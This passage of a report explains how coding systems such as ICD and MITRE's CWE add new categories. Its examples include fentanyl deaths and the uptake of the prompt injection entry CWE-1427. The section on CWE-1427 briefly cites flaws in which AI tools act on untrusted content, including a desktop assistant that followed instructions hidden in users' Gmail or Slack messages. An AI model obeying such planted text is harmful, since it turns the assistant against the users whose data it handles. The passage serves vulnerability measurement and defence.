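Countries also gave the same condition different codes. WHO's *Updates 3 & 4 in relation to COVID-19 coding in ICD-10* warned that some computer systems might need temporary national codes. The NHS put post-COVID condition in U07.4, probably because U07 was one of the blocks it had already loaded. An international study that searched only for U09 would find no such cases in the British data. In December 2022, Public Health Scotland's *Scottish Clinical Coding Standards No 34* introduced an extra digit for records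 in which a doctor wrote "Long COVID", which suggests the neutral category was too broad for some purposes.

### What a reserved code can't do

A blank code saves the time needed to change software, but someone still has to notice the new disease and decide it qualifies. For COVID-19, WHO's committee met because WHO had declared an emergency. A problem that grows gradually may never prompt such a meeting. Fentanyl is an example, since ICD-10 groups fentanyl deaths with those from other synthetic opioids.

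Coders also need instructions. WHO published its international guidelines for recording COVID-19 deaths in April 2020, about two months after it assigned the first code. In the meantime, a doctor might write "pneumonia" on one certificate and "COVID-19" on another for patients with the same illness, and a coder could use the new code only for the second death.

Emergency codes also separate new diseases from related ones. The U chapter contains a mosquito-borne infection, a lung injury from vaping and a coronavirus, which have little in common except that WHO needed codes for them quickly. An analyst who adds up a country's lung diseases from the respiratory chapter will miss both vaping injuries and COVID-19. Moving the codes to more logical chapters later would fix this but create another break in the figures.

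The supply of blank codes is limited too. In the NHS list, nine of the 20 codes under U06 and U07 now have a meaning, seven of them for COVID-19 and its consequences. WHO can reserve more, but each new block has to be in every country's software before an emergency, or its codes will be no faster to introduce than ordinary ones.

### Several releases a year

The CWE has no emergency codes, but MITRE can publish a new version at any time and usually publishes several a year. The CWE program's news page for 2026 lists four versions on three dates.

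| Version | Date | New weaknesses | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19.1 | 21 January | 0 | Unscheduled correction of wrong links between entries |
| 4.20 | 30 April | 0 | A list of weaknesses related to AI products; more examples and advice for coders |
| 5.0 | 28 October | 16 | New weaknesses and a new data format |
| 4.21 | 28 October | – | The content of 5.0 in the old format |

A new category can face a long wait even when releases are frequent. MITRE released no new weaknesses between January and late October 2026, so one that was ready in early May would have waited almost six months, about the average wait under a yearly calendar with no preparation time. To judge a calendar, an analyst should count only the releases that add categories.

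The other releases were still useful. In January, MITRE fixed wrong links that could have misled users of a list based on the 2025 Top 25, rather than leaving the correction until April. The April version revised the advice on mapping flaws for more than 15 entries. Such advice can change which entry a coder chooses, and therefore the counts, even when the list of weaknesses stays the same.

#### The change to version 5.0

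In version 5.0, MITRE moved the list to a new format called Schema 8.0. Security tools download the CWE as a structured file and find information in it by label. MITRE had used the label "Category" for a collection of related weaknesses, but users often confused it with "class", the term for a broad weakness. MITRE renamed the label "Grouping", so tools that search the new file for "Category" will find nothing.

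MITRE announced the change on 3 September with a draft of the format and sample data, and sent a reminder on 5 October. Tool makers had 55 days from the announcement to prepare for the release. They could also postpone the work by using the parallel version 4.21, and MITRE plans to continue the 4.x series in the old format. Keeping the old format available protects users from a sudden failure, but MITRE now has to maintain two editions.

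The new format should help with some of the problems editors and analysts face. Editors can now mark two weaknesses as overlapping and state how they differ, for example in behaviour or type of technology. That would be useful for processor flaws, where older and newer entries partly overlap. Each entry can also credit more than one submission, which may explain why the two 2023 submissions on prompt injection appear only in the newer version of CWE-1427's history.

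The change also made it harder to see what else was new. MITRE recorded major changes to 1,179 of the 1,450 existing entries, or 81%, compared with 128 in the April version. Most of these presumably reflect the new format rather than a new meaning, so someone checking whether MITRE had redefined a particular weakness could not rely on the "major change" label and would have to read the details. MITRE could have avoided this by publishing the new format and the new definitions in separate releases, but that would have meant more work and a longer wait for one of them.

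### Choosing how to publish

The managers of a smaller scheme can borrow from both systems. Suppose the safety office in the heated-vest example publishes its categories each January. It could also add five blank codes, 901 to 905, to its software and send them to every organisation that receives its data. If reports of burning battery packs arrive in February, the office names 901 "battery-heated clothing (provisional)" and sends coders a short definition with two examples. Coders can use the code that week instead of waiting eleven months for the next revision.

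The office should decide in advance who can activate a blank code and on what evidence. If it requires a declared emergency, as WHO in effect did for COVID-19, it will miss slow-growing problems. If any coder can request a code, the five codes will soon run out. A reasonable rule might require two staff members to read the narratives and agree that at least three incidents share a cause that no existing category covers. The office could drop the minimum of three for a failure that might kill many people at once.

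Calling a category provisional lets the office issue it before the definition is perfect, but the label doesn't ensure that anyone will improve it. The "interim" American codes for AIDS lasted eight years in hospital records, with only modest changes, and twelve years in death statistics. So the office should schedule a review when it activates the code, perhaps for the second January list after that. By then it would have one to two years of reports, enough to decide whether to keep the category, widen it to all heated clothing and bedding, or withdraw it.

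Fixed dates are still better for ordinary changes. Hospitals can train coders and test software once a year, and a category that starts on 1 January covers a full calendar year of data. The American codes started in October 1986 and April 2020, so analysts had to combine old and new codes for both years. In an emergency, that inconvenience is much less serious than losing months of records. Waiting usually makes sense for a category that only divides an existing one more finely.

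Whatever the revision calendar, each record should state which version of the list the coder used, because a code's meaning can change between versions. In American hospital records, 042 meant AIDS until the end of September 1994 and any HIV-related illness from the next day. Death records kept the older meaning until the United States moved to ICD-10 for the 1999 data, so the two sets of records used the code differently for more than four years. A researcher who compared them without checking the versions could have greatly overestimated how many people were being treated for AIDS, or greatly underestimated how many of them were dying of it.

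Tables that match old codes to new ones only partly solve the problem. WHO publishes them between ICD-10 and ICD-11 and between successive updates of ICD-11, but warns against using them to convert records automatically. When a new edition splits an old code in two, the table can list both new codes, but someone has to read each record's narrative to know which one applies.

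## Getting coders to use the category

A published category adds nothing to the count until coders assign it to new cases. The adoption lag, the time between a category's publication and its routine use, can be long for ordinary reasons. A coder may not have heard of the category, or the software may not accept it yet, as with the vaping code in American hospitals. The coder's organisation may use a shortened list that omits the category, or have such a backlog that nobody codes the record.

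These losses compound. Suppose 100 records belong in a new category, and each of four steps keeps 80% of the records that reach it: someone has time to code the record, the coder's list includes the category, the coder knows about it, and the narrative has enough detail to justify choosing it. Only 41 records end up in the category (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The total doesn't show where the other 59 were lost, so an editor who wants to raise it has to check each step separately.

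### The NVD's short list

According to the National Vulnerability Database, its analysts assign the most specific entry they can find in View-1003, a simplified list of 130 weaknesses, rather than choosing from the full CWE, which had 944 for most of 2026. The short list saves time for a team that codes tens of thousands of records a year.

If a flaw's cause isn't on the short list, the analyst uses a broader entry above it in the CWE hierarchy. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists the prompt injection entry, CWE-1427, under CWE-77, command injection, in the full hierarchy, but shows no place for it in the short list. So an NVD analyst who recognised a prompt injection at once would still probably record it as command injection, a category that also includes many flaws unrelated to language models.

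The NVD also has two residual codes, one for flaws that don't fit the short list and one for records with too little information. An analyst could look for new types of flaw in the first group, but prompt injection never appears there because it fits a broader category on the short list.

The short list has also affected coders outside the NVD. The NVD grades the organisations that issue CVE numbers (CNAs) by comparing their codes with its own. In an older audit, NVD analysts marked some codes as mismatches with the reason "CWE from CNA not within 1003 View". For one flaw from 2020, the CNA had chosen CWE-757, which covers software that agrees to use a weaker algorithm than it needs to, while the NVD had chosen CWE-287, improper authentication. So a CNA that wanted a good grade had a reason to avoid any entry the NVD didn't use, including every new one.

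Under the current, more lenient rules, a code from outside the short list counts as a match if it is a more specific form of the NVD's choice. In NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026), an audit of the security firm VulnCheck, "heap-based buffer overflow" matches the NVD's broader "out-of-bounds write". The issuer no longer loses marks for the specific code, but anyone who counts the NVD's own codes still sees only the broad entry. Even with this allowance, only 25 of the 42 codes in the audit matched, so two sets of professional coders disagreed on about 40%.

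### The 2025 Top 25

Until 2025, MITRE's annual ranking of dangerous weaknesses also left out categories that weren't on the NVD's short list. Before calculating the ranking, MITRE replaced each code from outside the list with the nearest broader entry on it, or dropped the code if there was none. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that the team has stopped doing this and now counts the codes as coders assigned them. Four weaknesses that the old method had kept out then appeared in the ranking, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025).

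This makes new entries countable, but a new type is still very unlikely to appear in the Top 25. MITRE multiplies a weakness's average severity, scaled from 0 to 1, by its frequency and by 100. The frequency is also scaled:

Frequency = (count − lowest count) ÷ (highest count − lowest count)

Cross-site scripting, the top entry, gained more than 3,000 records in the 2025 edition, so the highest count is at least that large. A weakness with 29 records would have a frequency below 0.01 and a score below 1 out of 100, even if every flaw had the maximum severity. Someone looking for new types should therefore use the full table of counts rather than the ranking.

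#### Suggestions for 9,468 records

For the 2025 edition, MITRE also tried to correct doubtful codes. A program picked out 9,468 (24%) of 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025 because their code was too broad, was often misused, or differed from the one MITRE's keyword matcher proposed. The matcher relies on words that pointed to particular weaknesses in earlier years, so it is probably least useful for new types of weakness.

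A language-model tool built by Chris Madden of Yahoo then looked for more specific codes for each of these records. It could draw on the full text of the CWE, so it could in principle propose an entry that no coder had ever used. MITRE reports that the tool sometimes seemed to use technical details in linked documents that human analysts would have missed for lack of time or expertise. Reviewers did not always accept its suggestions, but MITRE considers them a good starting point.

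The main limit was the time people had to check the suggestions. On 19 August 2025 MITRE emailed the 281 organisations that had issued the records. By 17 November, 170 of them had confirmed or corrected 2,459 records, or 26% of the total. MITRE staff checked others, including 738 that MITRE had issued itself and 1,884 from one prolific organisation that often listed a specific weakness alongside its broader parent. That leaves roughly 4,400 doubtful records, or nearly half the total, which may have kept their original codes.

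### Coding only the priority flaws

Since 15 April 2026, the NVD's overstretched analysts have routinely coded only priority flaws. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST also moved every unprocessed record published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" group. That backlog dated back to early 2024.

A flaw now has priority if attackers are known to have exploited it, or if it affects software that the US federal government uses or that a 2021 executive order defines as critical (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026, *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*). These criteria are sensible for deciding what to repair first, but they work badly for finding new types of failure, because a new type often starts in new products that few agencies have bought and few attackers have noticed.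 Many of the flaws that carry CWE-1427 are in small AI tools like this. Users can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular record, but someone first has to know that the record is interesting.

NIST has also stopped re-analysing every record that someone modifies after its first analysis. It now re-analyses a record only if it learns of a change that materially affects its data. A flaw coded before a new category existed is therefore now less likely to be re-analysed.

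The decision leaves most of the coding to the organisations that issue CVE numbers. They supplied a weakness code for 53% of the records in MITRE's 2024 dataset and 67% in the 2025 one. If the share were still 67%, over 33,000 of the more than 100,000 CVE records published in 2026 would have arrived without a code. CISA adds codes to some of these later, but the rest may never appear in any count of weaknesses.

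The change may also help new types, however. Issuers can use the whole CWE, so as the NVD codes fewer records, fewer of those that fit a new entry will be coded under a broad one from the NVD's short list. Issuers also know their own products, and MITRE sees some improvement in their choices. Codes that MITRE discourages as too broad fell from 10.2% of the codes in the 2024 Top 25 to 5.4% in 2025. Part of that fall comes from ending the conversion to the short list, but MITRE found a reduction even with the old method.

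### How often coders use the prompt injection category

MITRE released CWE-1427 in November 2024, and the first CVE record to use it appeared 86 days later. The next seems to have appeared only in October 2025. Public databases give different counts of how many records use it now.

| Database | Latest record in the count | Records with CWE-1427 |
|---|---|---|
| GCVE | 3 August 2026 | 19 |
| vuln.today | 6 November 2026 | 17 |
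| CIRCL | 11 November 2026 | 29 |

The highest and most recent figure is 29. The page for the same entry on vuln.today is incomplete. It lacks a GitLab flaw from July and a flaw in the coding tool DeepSeek-Reasonix from 6 November, both coded CWE-1427. It also includes a flaw in which a Johnson Controls installer loads an attacker's file in place of the real one. That flaw has nothing to do with prompts, and someone probably typed CWE-1427 instead of CWE-427, the entry for unsafe search paths. With so few records, one such error is several percent of the total.

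Use is rising. If GCVE and CIRCL compile their lists in the same way, the count grew by half in a little over three months. But early growth depended on very few coders. GCVE's page on CWE-1427 shows that Salesforce published four of the first six records on a single day, 4 November 2025, for flaws in two of its products. By November 2026, VulnCheck and VulDB were using the code too. They matter more because each publishes thousands of CVE records every six months. Counting the organisations that use a category, as well as the records, would show whether its use is spreading or one coder is adding most of the records.

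#### Comparing the codes with the text

Judging whether coders use the category routinely requires knowing how many records should carry it. No complete count of CVE records that describe prompt injection exists, but a sample of GitHub security advisories gives a rough idea. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, two people independently read 100 advisories on packages connected with language models, published between January 2025 and January 2026. They found prompt injection in 18. Their agreement across all the risk types they looked for was good (kappa 0.76).

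The sample came from 260 advisories, so about 47 of the 260 probably involved prompt injection, or roughly 31 to 62 allowing for sampling error. In the same 13 months, only about six records in the entire CVE list carried CWE-1427, and some of those were for commercial products, which the GitHub sample did not cover.

The 18 advisories mostly had older codes. Five carried CWE-77 (command injection) and four carried CWE-79 (cross-site scripting). The study lists every pairing of a risk and a code that occurred at least four times. CWE-1427 isn't in the list, so at most three of the 18 advisories (17%) can have carried it, far below the 80% suggested earlier as a test of routine use.

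Some of the older codes are probably right. In ten of the 18 cases the software also handled the model's output carelessly, and in ten the model had more power than it needed. If a program passes a model's output unchecked to the command line, command injection is a fair description of the mistake. The readers also used OWASP's broad definition of prompt injection, while MITRE tells coders that indirect injection may need a different entry. Coders could therefore be using CWE-1427 for more than 17% of the flaws that strictly belong under it, but nobody seems to have measured this.

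Searching the descriptions for "prompt injection" would not settle the question, because it would miss flaws that are coded correctly but described in other words. Issuers now borrow the category's own wording, and Salesforce's descriptions, for example, refer to "improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting". The description of GitLab's July flaw mentions "untrusted content processed by the AI-assisted code review functionality".

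Reading every record by hand is reliable but slow. Five security researchers reviewed 2,888 flaws in AI software for *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* and found 41 that an attacker could exploit only if a language model was involved. About 27 of the 41 had older codes for injection or code execution. The researchers had to trace each attack themselves because existing records don't reliably show whether a model was involved.

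### Sorting 128,000 records by machine

Maugeri tried to avoid the manual work by using his system of AI agents. One agent proposed a group for each CVE record, and another criticised the proposal. The system then used a NIST classification published in 2025 to sort the attacks on AI. The system covered about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025.

| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
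| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks on AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Two thirds of the AI-related records describe traditional flaws in the software around models. Records of attacks on AI became noticeable only from 2024. The 670 records of such attacks can't be compared directly with the number of CWE-1427 records, because they include attacks other than prompt injection, such as poisoning a model's training data. But even if only a tenth were prompt injection, that would be about 67 cases, several times the number labeled CWE-1427 when the study came out in October 2025.

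As in the searches for scooter injuries, false alarms could outnumber real cases because the target is so rare. If the system wrongly labelled just 0.5% of the other records as attacks on AI, it would produce about 640 false cases, nearly as many as it reported in total. It probably also misses some attacks, since CVE descriptions are short and may not mention that a model was involved. Maugeri recommends adding the full text of security advisories and the related CWE entries, and using more advanced models. He also found that parts of the NIST classification had few records, which could mean that those attacks are rare or that people who find them don't request CVE numbers.

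### Notes, forms and training

Coders can use an entry's mapping note to check when the entry applies and when to look elsewhere. The note is the easiest remedy because MITRE can revise it without changing the category. MITRE also labels each entry as allowed, allowed with review, discouraged or prohibited for coding. Use of discouraged codes has halved, which suggests that such advice has some effect, but many coders still choose very broad entries. In the data for *Multi-Class vs. Multi-Label BERT for CVE-to-CWE Mapping* (2026), CWE-707, which covers failures to neutralise input of any kind, appears 194 times, while its more specific descendants have single-digit counts.

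Coders also ignore notes that don't match how they think. The note on CWE-1427 includes a warning about indirect injection, yet at least four of the ten most recent records on vuln.today explicitly describe indirect injection. One concerns OpenHuman, a desktop assistant that would follow instructions hidden in a user's Gmail or Slack messages. Coders have in effect widened the category. MITRE could accept this and rewrite the note, or add a separate entry for indirect injection. If the note stays as it is, two careful coders can treat the same flaw differently.

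Reporting forms can help earlier, while the person who found the flaw still remembers the details. GitHub's advisories have no field for the involvement of a language model, so the researchers who sampled them had to examine 133 packages by hand to decide which were relevant. A form could include the question "Did the attack depend on how an AI model responded to text?" A reporter can answer that without having heard of CWE-1427, and the software could then show the coder the AI-related entries. Even if the coder picked an old code, the answer would let an analyst find the record later.

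Many companies would need a suitable form first. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), apparently another version of the study of AI vendors by Piao and colleagues, found that many makers of AI applications had only generic disclosure documents that did not address AI security. Companies that provide the models were the most likely to mention AI flaws explicitly, but most AI flaws that qualify for a CVE number arise in applications.

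Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, told Help Net Security in *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that new coders often find it hard to separate a vulnerability from the weakness behind it. They code what the attacker achieved instead of the mistake that made it possible, a habit that training has to correct. If a prompt injection let an attacker run a command, for example, they would choose command injection. The CWE program covered this problem in a podcast in May 2026 and has since started a group that will hold quarterly workshops on accurate coding.

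General training reaches mainly people who are already interested. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) records that many participants at a July 2026 forum wanted more working groups, blog posts and meetings to share knowledge. MITRE was more direct in its emails about the Top 25, sending each organisation its own doubtful records, and 60% replied. An editor who issues a new category could do the same. For prompt injection, the editor could search recent records under CWE-74, CWE-77 and CWE-94 for words such as "prompt" and "LLM", and send the results to the organisations that coded them.

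None of this helps if the record is too vague. MITRE notes that even some flaws attackers have exploited are described in too little detail to code accurately. NEISS coders had a similar problem with electric bicycles.

### Automatic suggestions

A program that proposes a code for each record could reduce the backlog, and NIST plans to develop automated systems while it concentrates on priority flaws. In recent tests, such programs did well on common weaknesses but badly on rare ones.

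Dixit and colleagues trained a small language model on CVE records from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 records from 2024. It chose the same weakness as the NVD for 70.9% of them. For the 3,023 test records whose weakness was not among the 100 most common in the training data, it agreed with the NVD only 7.0% of the time. Its agreement on the rest works out to about 77%. A simpler program based on word frequencies agreed with the NVD on 67.2% of all the test records. It got none of the less common weaknesses right because it could choose only from the 100 most common.

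A new category is the extreme case of a rare one because it starts with no coded examples. CWE-1427 did not exist until November 2024, so the NVD did not use it when it first coded records from 2022 and 2023. A program trained on those codes would have learned to put prompt injection under an older entry. It would then repeat that choice on new records quickly and consistently, which would make the older entry's count look very reliable.

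High overall accuracy can hide this problem. Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, reports 87.4% accuracy for a program that chooses among 205 weakness categories. Its macro F1 score, which gives every category equal weight however many records it has, is only 60.7%. The test records were easier than average, since Mosievskiy kept only those on which the NVD's code and an AI-generated code agreed. The program's accuracy on a separate benchmark was 75.6%.

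Giving a language model the definitions, as Madden's tool does, is more promising than training it on more of the usual data, because a definition is available on the day MITRE issues a category. More of the usual training data won't fill the gap. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) found 555 weaknesses that MITRE allows coders to use but that had no vulnerable examples in any dataset it analysed. Summers warns that language models still make some of the mistakes inexperienced people make. They guess the weakness from the damage, and they treat words as equivalent when the CWE gives them different meanings.

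Coders may also accept a wrong suggestion because it saves time, and the wrong code may then end up in the training data for the next version of the program. To prevent this, each record should state whether a person or a program chose the code, and developers should leave unchecked machine codes out of the training data. They should also test the program separately on categories issued in the past two years, using hand-coded records. The program needs a "no category fits" option, because if it must always choose an existing category, it will file the next new type of failure under an old one.

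## Counting what was missed

A new category normally covers only incidents recorded after its release. Earlier cases keep their old codes, and some incidents were never recorded. The formula for incidents missed during a lag gives only a rough total. If the narratives survive, analysts can get a more accurate count by recoding, which means assigning the new category to old records. They have to estimate the number of incidents that nobody recorded.

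### Fentanyl and its shared code

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid prescribed for severe pain and also made illegally. When it contributes to an overdose death in the United States, the death record gets ICD-10 code T40.4, "other synthetic narcotics". The same code covers tramadol, another prescription painkiller, and the nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids. Only a few drugs, such as heroin, methadone and cocaine, have their own codes.

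The missing detail was often written on the death certificate. Staff at NCHS, the US health statistics office, code about two thirds of overdose deaths by hand, so many of them must have read the word "fentanyl" and then entered a code that did not identify it.

To recover the names of drugs, NCHS and the Food and Drug Administration wrote programs that search the wording of death certificates. Trinidad, Warner and colleagues (2016), in *Using Literal Text From the Death Certificate to Enhance Mortality Statistics*, explain why a plain keyword search, like the ones for scooter injuries, would not do. A search for the antibiotic methicillin, for example, would find people who died of methicillin-resistant infections. The programs therefore also check the words around each drug. One of the report's examples is "Ingested illicit and Rx drugs (heroin and methadone); Hx of opioid abuse", where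 "Rx" means prescription and "Hx" means history. The programs process it in five steps:

1. Convert the text to capitals and remove symbols and numbers.
2. Find the drug terms, here "drugs", "heroin", "methadone" and "opioid".
3. Attach descriptions such as "illicit and Rx" to the terms they describe.
4. Replace each run of drug terms with an asterisk, which leaves "INGESTED * HX OF * ABUSE".
5. Match "INGESTED *" and "HX OF * ABUSE" to a list of phrases that the team had already sorted by whether they rule out a role for the drug.

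The asterisks let one phrase cover any drug or combination of drugs. Even so, by June 2015 the team had 1,641 phrases and 2,865 search terms, including brand names, street names and common misspellings. In the 2013 records, the programs found 72,518 deaths with a drug named on the certificate and ruled out a role for drugs in 7,456 of them.

The table shows the results for fentanyl. The figures up to 2016 come from *Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Fentanyl, 2011–2016* (Spencer, Warner and colleagues, 2019), and the later ones from *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths* (Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad, 2026).

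| Year | Overdose deaths involving fentanyl | Overdose deaths with a drug or drug class on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,663 | 75.0% |
| 2012 | 1,615 | 76.0% |
| 2013 | 1,919 | 77.9% |
| 2014 | 4,223 | 80.7% |
| 2015 | 8,251 | 83.1% |
| 2016 | 18,335 | 85.4% |
| 2017 | 27,542 | 87.7% |
| 2018 | 30,293 | 92.0% |
| 2021 | 70,523 | 95.2% |
| 2022 | 73,944 | 95.8% |
| 2023 | 73,297 | 96.0% |

The steepest later rise came in 2020, when the death rate went from 11.2 to 17.4 per 100,000 people, according to *Estimates of Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Fentanyl, Methamphetamine, Cocaine, Heroin, and Oxycodone* (Spencer, Warner and colleagues, 2023).

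The shared code, T40.4, gave a much weaker signal at first. *What Your Death Certificate Says About You May Be Wrong*, a critical review of the CDC's opioid statistics, reports 3,105 deaths under the code in 2013 and 19,413 in 2016. Comparing these figures with the text-search counts shows that fentanyl accounted for about 62% of the code's deaths in 2013 and 94% in 2016. Deaths under the code grew about sixfold in those three years, while fentanyl deaths grew almost tenfold. The code had become a good stand-in for fentanyl by 2016, but a warning would have been most useful in 2013, when it was still a poor one.

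In spring 2013, Rhode Island officials told the CDC about ten deaths involving acetyl fentanyl, a chemical relative of fentanyl. National fentanyl deaths then rose from 385 in the third quarter of that year to 635 in the fourth. Trinidad's team published the search method in December 2016, alongside a companion study of deaths from 2010 to 2014. National counts based on the method arrived about three years after the rise began, even though the evidence was already on the death certificates.

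The shared code also distorted the count of prescription opioid deaths. The CDC used to calculate this count by combining T40.4 with two other codes, so it included deaths from illegal fentanyl. The total for 2016 was 32,445. CDC analysts later proposed leaving T40.4 out, which cut the total to 17,087. They conceded that this figure was probably too low, because it also left out deaths from prescribed fentanyl and tramadol.

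### Errors in the recoded counts

The programs themselves made few mistakes. Trinidad's team checked their results by reading 2,000 records by hand. Of the 4,487 drug mentions the programs had counted, 97% were correct, and the programs had missed another 52. Some errors came from abbreviations, as when the programs counted "PCP" as the drug phencyclidine but the doctor meant *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Others came from typing errors, such as "OPIOID ANDALPRAZOLAM OVERDOSE", where the programs missed alprazolam.

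The team drew the 2,000 records for this test from deaths that the programs or the ICD codes had already linked to drugs, so the sample could not include a death that both had missed. They therefore did not calculate what share of all drug deaths the programs find.

The search terms need regular updates, because illegal producers keep changing the drug's chemistry. When Spencer's team added more misspellings and chemical relatives for the 2019 report, the extra terms added only 7 deaths to the count for 2011 and 23 to the count for 2014. Garnett's team applied its updated list to every year from 2017 to 2023. This changes some published totals but keeps the years comparable, because a new term can't create a rise in the year it was added.

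Omissions from the certificates are a much bigger problem. A doctor or coroner can't name fentanyl if nobody tested for it. *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* (Slavova, Delcher and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that only 51% to 75% of medical examiners and coroners always request tests for fentanyl and heroin. It also puts the share of overdose certificates that name no specific drug at about 20%. NCHS therefore treats its counts as minimums.

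Better reporting can make an epidemic appear to worsen. In South Carolina, the recorded death rate from prescription opioids rose from 4.7 per 100,000 in 2013 to 9.3 in 2014. But in January 2014 the state began collecting drug names for all deaths, and the share of drug-poisoning death certificates that named a specific drug rose from 57.7% to 94.4%. If the unnamed drugs in 2013 had the same mix as the named ones, reporting at the 2014 level would have raised the 2013 rate to about 7.7, which would account for roughly two thirds of the increase.

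Spencer's team checked the national fentanyl figures in a similar way, by estimating what the earlier rates would have been under 2016 reporting standards. Applied to the raw totals, this correction raises the 2011 count from 1,663 to about 1,890. Fentanyl deaths then grow about 9.7-fold by 2016 instead of 11-fold, so most of the rise was real.

Researchers have used the same idea to estimate how many opioid deaths the official figures missed. Suppose a state has 1,000 overdose deaths and 800 of the certificates name a drug. If 480 of those 800, or 60%, involve opioids, then 60% of the other 200 probably do too, which adds 120 deaths. Slavova's team describes a study that did this for each state and year and concluded that some 70,000 accidental opioid deaths could have gone uncounted between 1999 and 2015. A more elaborate model gave a 2015 opioid death rate 21% above the reported one.

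These corrections work less well for a new drug. If a laboratory tests for heroin but not fentanyl, the death certificate of someone who took both will list heroin. The certificate then counts as complete, so the correction doesn't adjust it. The missing fentanyl would be found only if the laboratory still had a sample and tested it for fentanyl.

According to CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts for Specific Drugs*, the death certificate text doesn't show whether fentanyl was illegally made. The final annual data file omits this text, but NCHS keeps it in a separate database. If NCHS had kept only the codes, nobody could have recoded these deaths.

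### Splitting the hospital code

American hospitals got a separate code for fentanyl on 1 October 2020. Three codes replaced the old T40.4X: one for fentanyl and its chemical relatives, one for tramadol and one for other synthetic narcotics. In *Analysis of trends and usage of ICD-10-CM discharge diagnosis codes for poisonings*, Casillas, Scholl and colleagues (2022) compared emergency department visits at hospitals in 33 states and Washington, DC, in the year before and the year after the change.

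In the second year, hospitals recorded 13,551 visits for synthetic opioid overdoses and coded 10,281 of them (76%) as fentanyl. Fentanyl visits grew by an average of 6.1% a month, against 4.8% for all synthetic opioids. At those rates, fentanyl visits would double in a year and the total would rise by about three quarters. Casillas's team concludes that the old code had hidden the full extent of the increase.

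The 76% can't be reliably applied to earlier years, because fentanyl's share of the deaths under the shared code changed so much between 2013 and 2016. It also doesn't apply to people aged 65 and over, among whom tramadol visits outnumbered fentanyl visits. The codes are also uncertain, since many hospitals did not test for fentanyl and relied on what patients or bystanders told them.

As with the first HIV codes, an analyst who searched for the new fentanyl code alone would see a false rise, from no cases in September 2020 to hundreds in October. Adding up the cases under all three new codes avoids this, because together they cover the same cases as the old code.

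Even the combined total may have a small break. Casillas's team counted the old code only before the change and the new codes only after it, so their count left out any visit that a hospital still coded T40.4X in October. Working back from the yearly totals and average growth rates gives about 960 visits in September and 860 in October. Slow adoption of the new codes could explain this dip, as could the season or the pandemic.

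Some reporting systems adopted the codes late. In a notice dated 29 October 2020, a Tennessee health official told hospitals to start reporting the 12 new overdose codes to the state in January 2021, three months after the codes took effect (Coyne, 2020).

The code for deaths has not changed. In March 2026, Garnett's team still listed fentanyl under T40.4 with tramadol and the nitazenes, and CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* groups the drugs the same way. Hospital codes could change first because US officials control the version of ICD-10 that hospitals use, while death statistics follow WHO's version. Counting from the jump in late 2013, fentanyl got its own hospital code after about seven years and still had no mortality code of its own after more than twelve.

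Illegal fentanyl killed more than a thousand people in several US states between April 2005 and March 2007, and the CDC published a report on those deaths in 2008. If the wait for a hospital code is measured from the start of that outbreak, it lasted over fifteen years.

### Coding the same records twice

Statisticians can measure the effect of a new list by coding one set of records under both the old and new versions. They divide the new count for a cause by the old count to get its comparability ratio. A ratio of 1 means the change made no net difference, and a ratio of 0.8 means the new list puts 20% fewer of the same records under that cause.

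When the United States moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10, NCHS coded deaths from 1996 under both. In its preliminary results, the ratio of ICD-10 to ICD-9 deaths was about 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia and about 1.55 for Alzheimer's disease. Anyone who compared 1998 with 1999, the first year under ICD-10, without adjusting for these ratios would have seen a sharp fall in influenza and pneumonia deaths and a sharp rise in Alzheimer's deaths, mostly because the coding rules had changed.

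Suppose the safety office with the heated vests adds a category for heated clothing and recodes 500 of last year's reports. The number is invented.

| Category | Old list | New list | Comparability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| House fires | 200 | 190 | 0.95 |
| Electrical appliances | 150 | 135 | 0.90 |
| Other | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Heated clothing | – | 50 | None |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |

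If coders put 84 reports under clothing this year, the count seems to have dropped by 16% from last year's 100. But the new list would have given 80 last year, so the count has risen by 5%. Heated clothing has no ratio because its old count was zero, but recoding gives it a starting count of 50. If the category has 60 reports this year, the increase is 20%.

A ratio from one year becomes less reliable as the mix of cases changes. An estimate of fentanyl deaths in 2016 based on fentanyl's 2013 share of T40.4 would have missed about a third of them. Coders who reread old reports also know what to look for, so they may recognise more cases than they would on an ordinary working day. The office could test for this by mixing some old reports into the normal queue.

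Recoding a random sample is often enough. Say the office has 1,000 old clothing reports and rereads 200 of them. If 10 involve a heated vest, the best estimate for the whole category is 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 90. The office should take a separate sample from each category where vest reports might be, since fires and falls will contain different proportions of them. It should also keep the old code beside the new one so that others can check the work.

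### Estimating types that nobody has recorded

Recoding requires knowing which failure type to look for. Some statistical methods instead use the rare types in a collection to estimate how many others are missing. They need only a count of how often each type has appeared. Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species they have not yet found.

Take an invented tracker with 200 incidents of 30 types. Twelve of the types have appeared once and six have appeared twice. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet on the list:

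P = f₁/n = 12/200 = 6%

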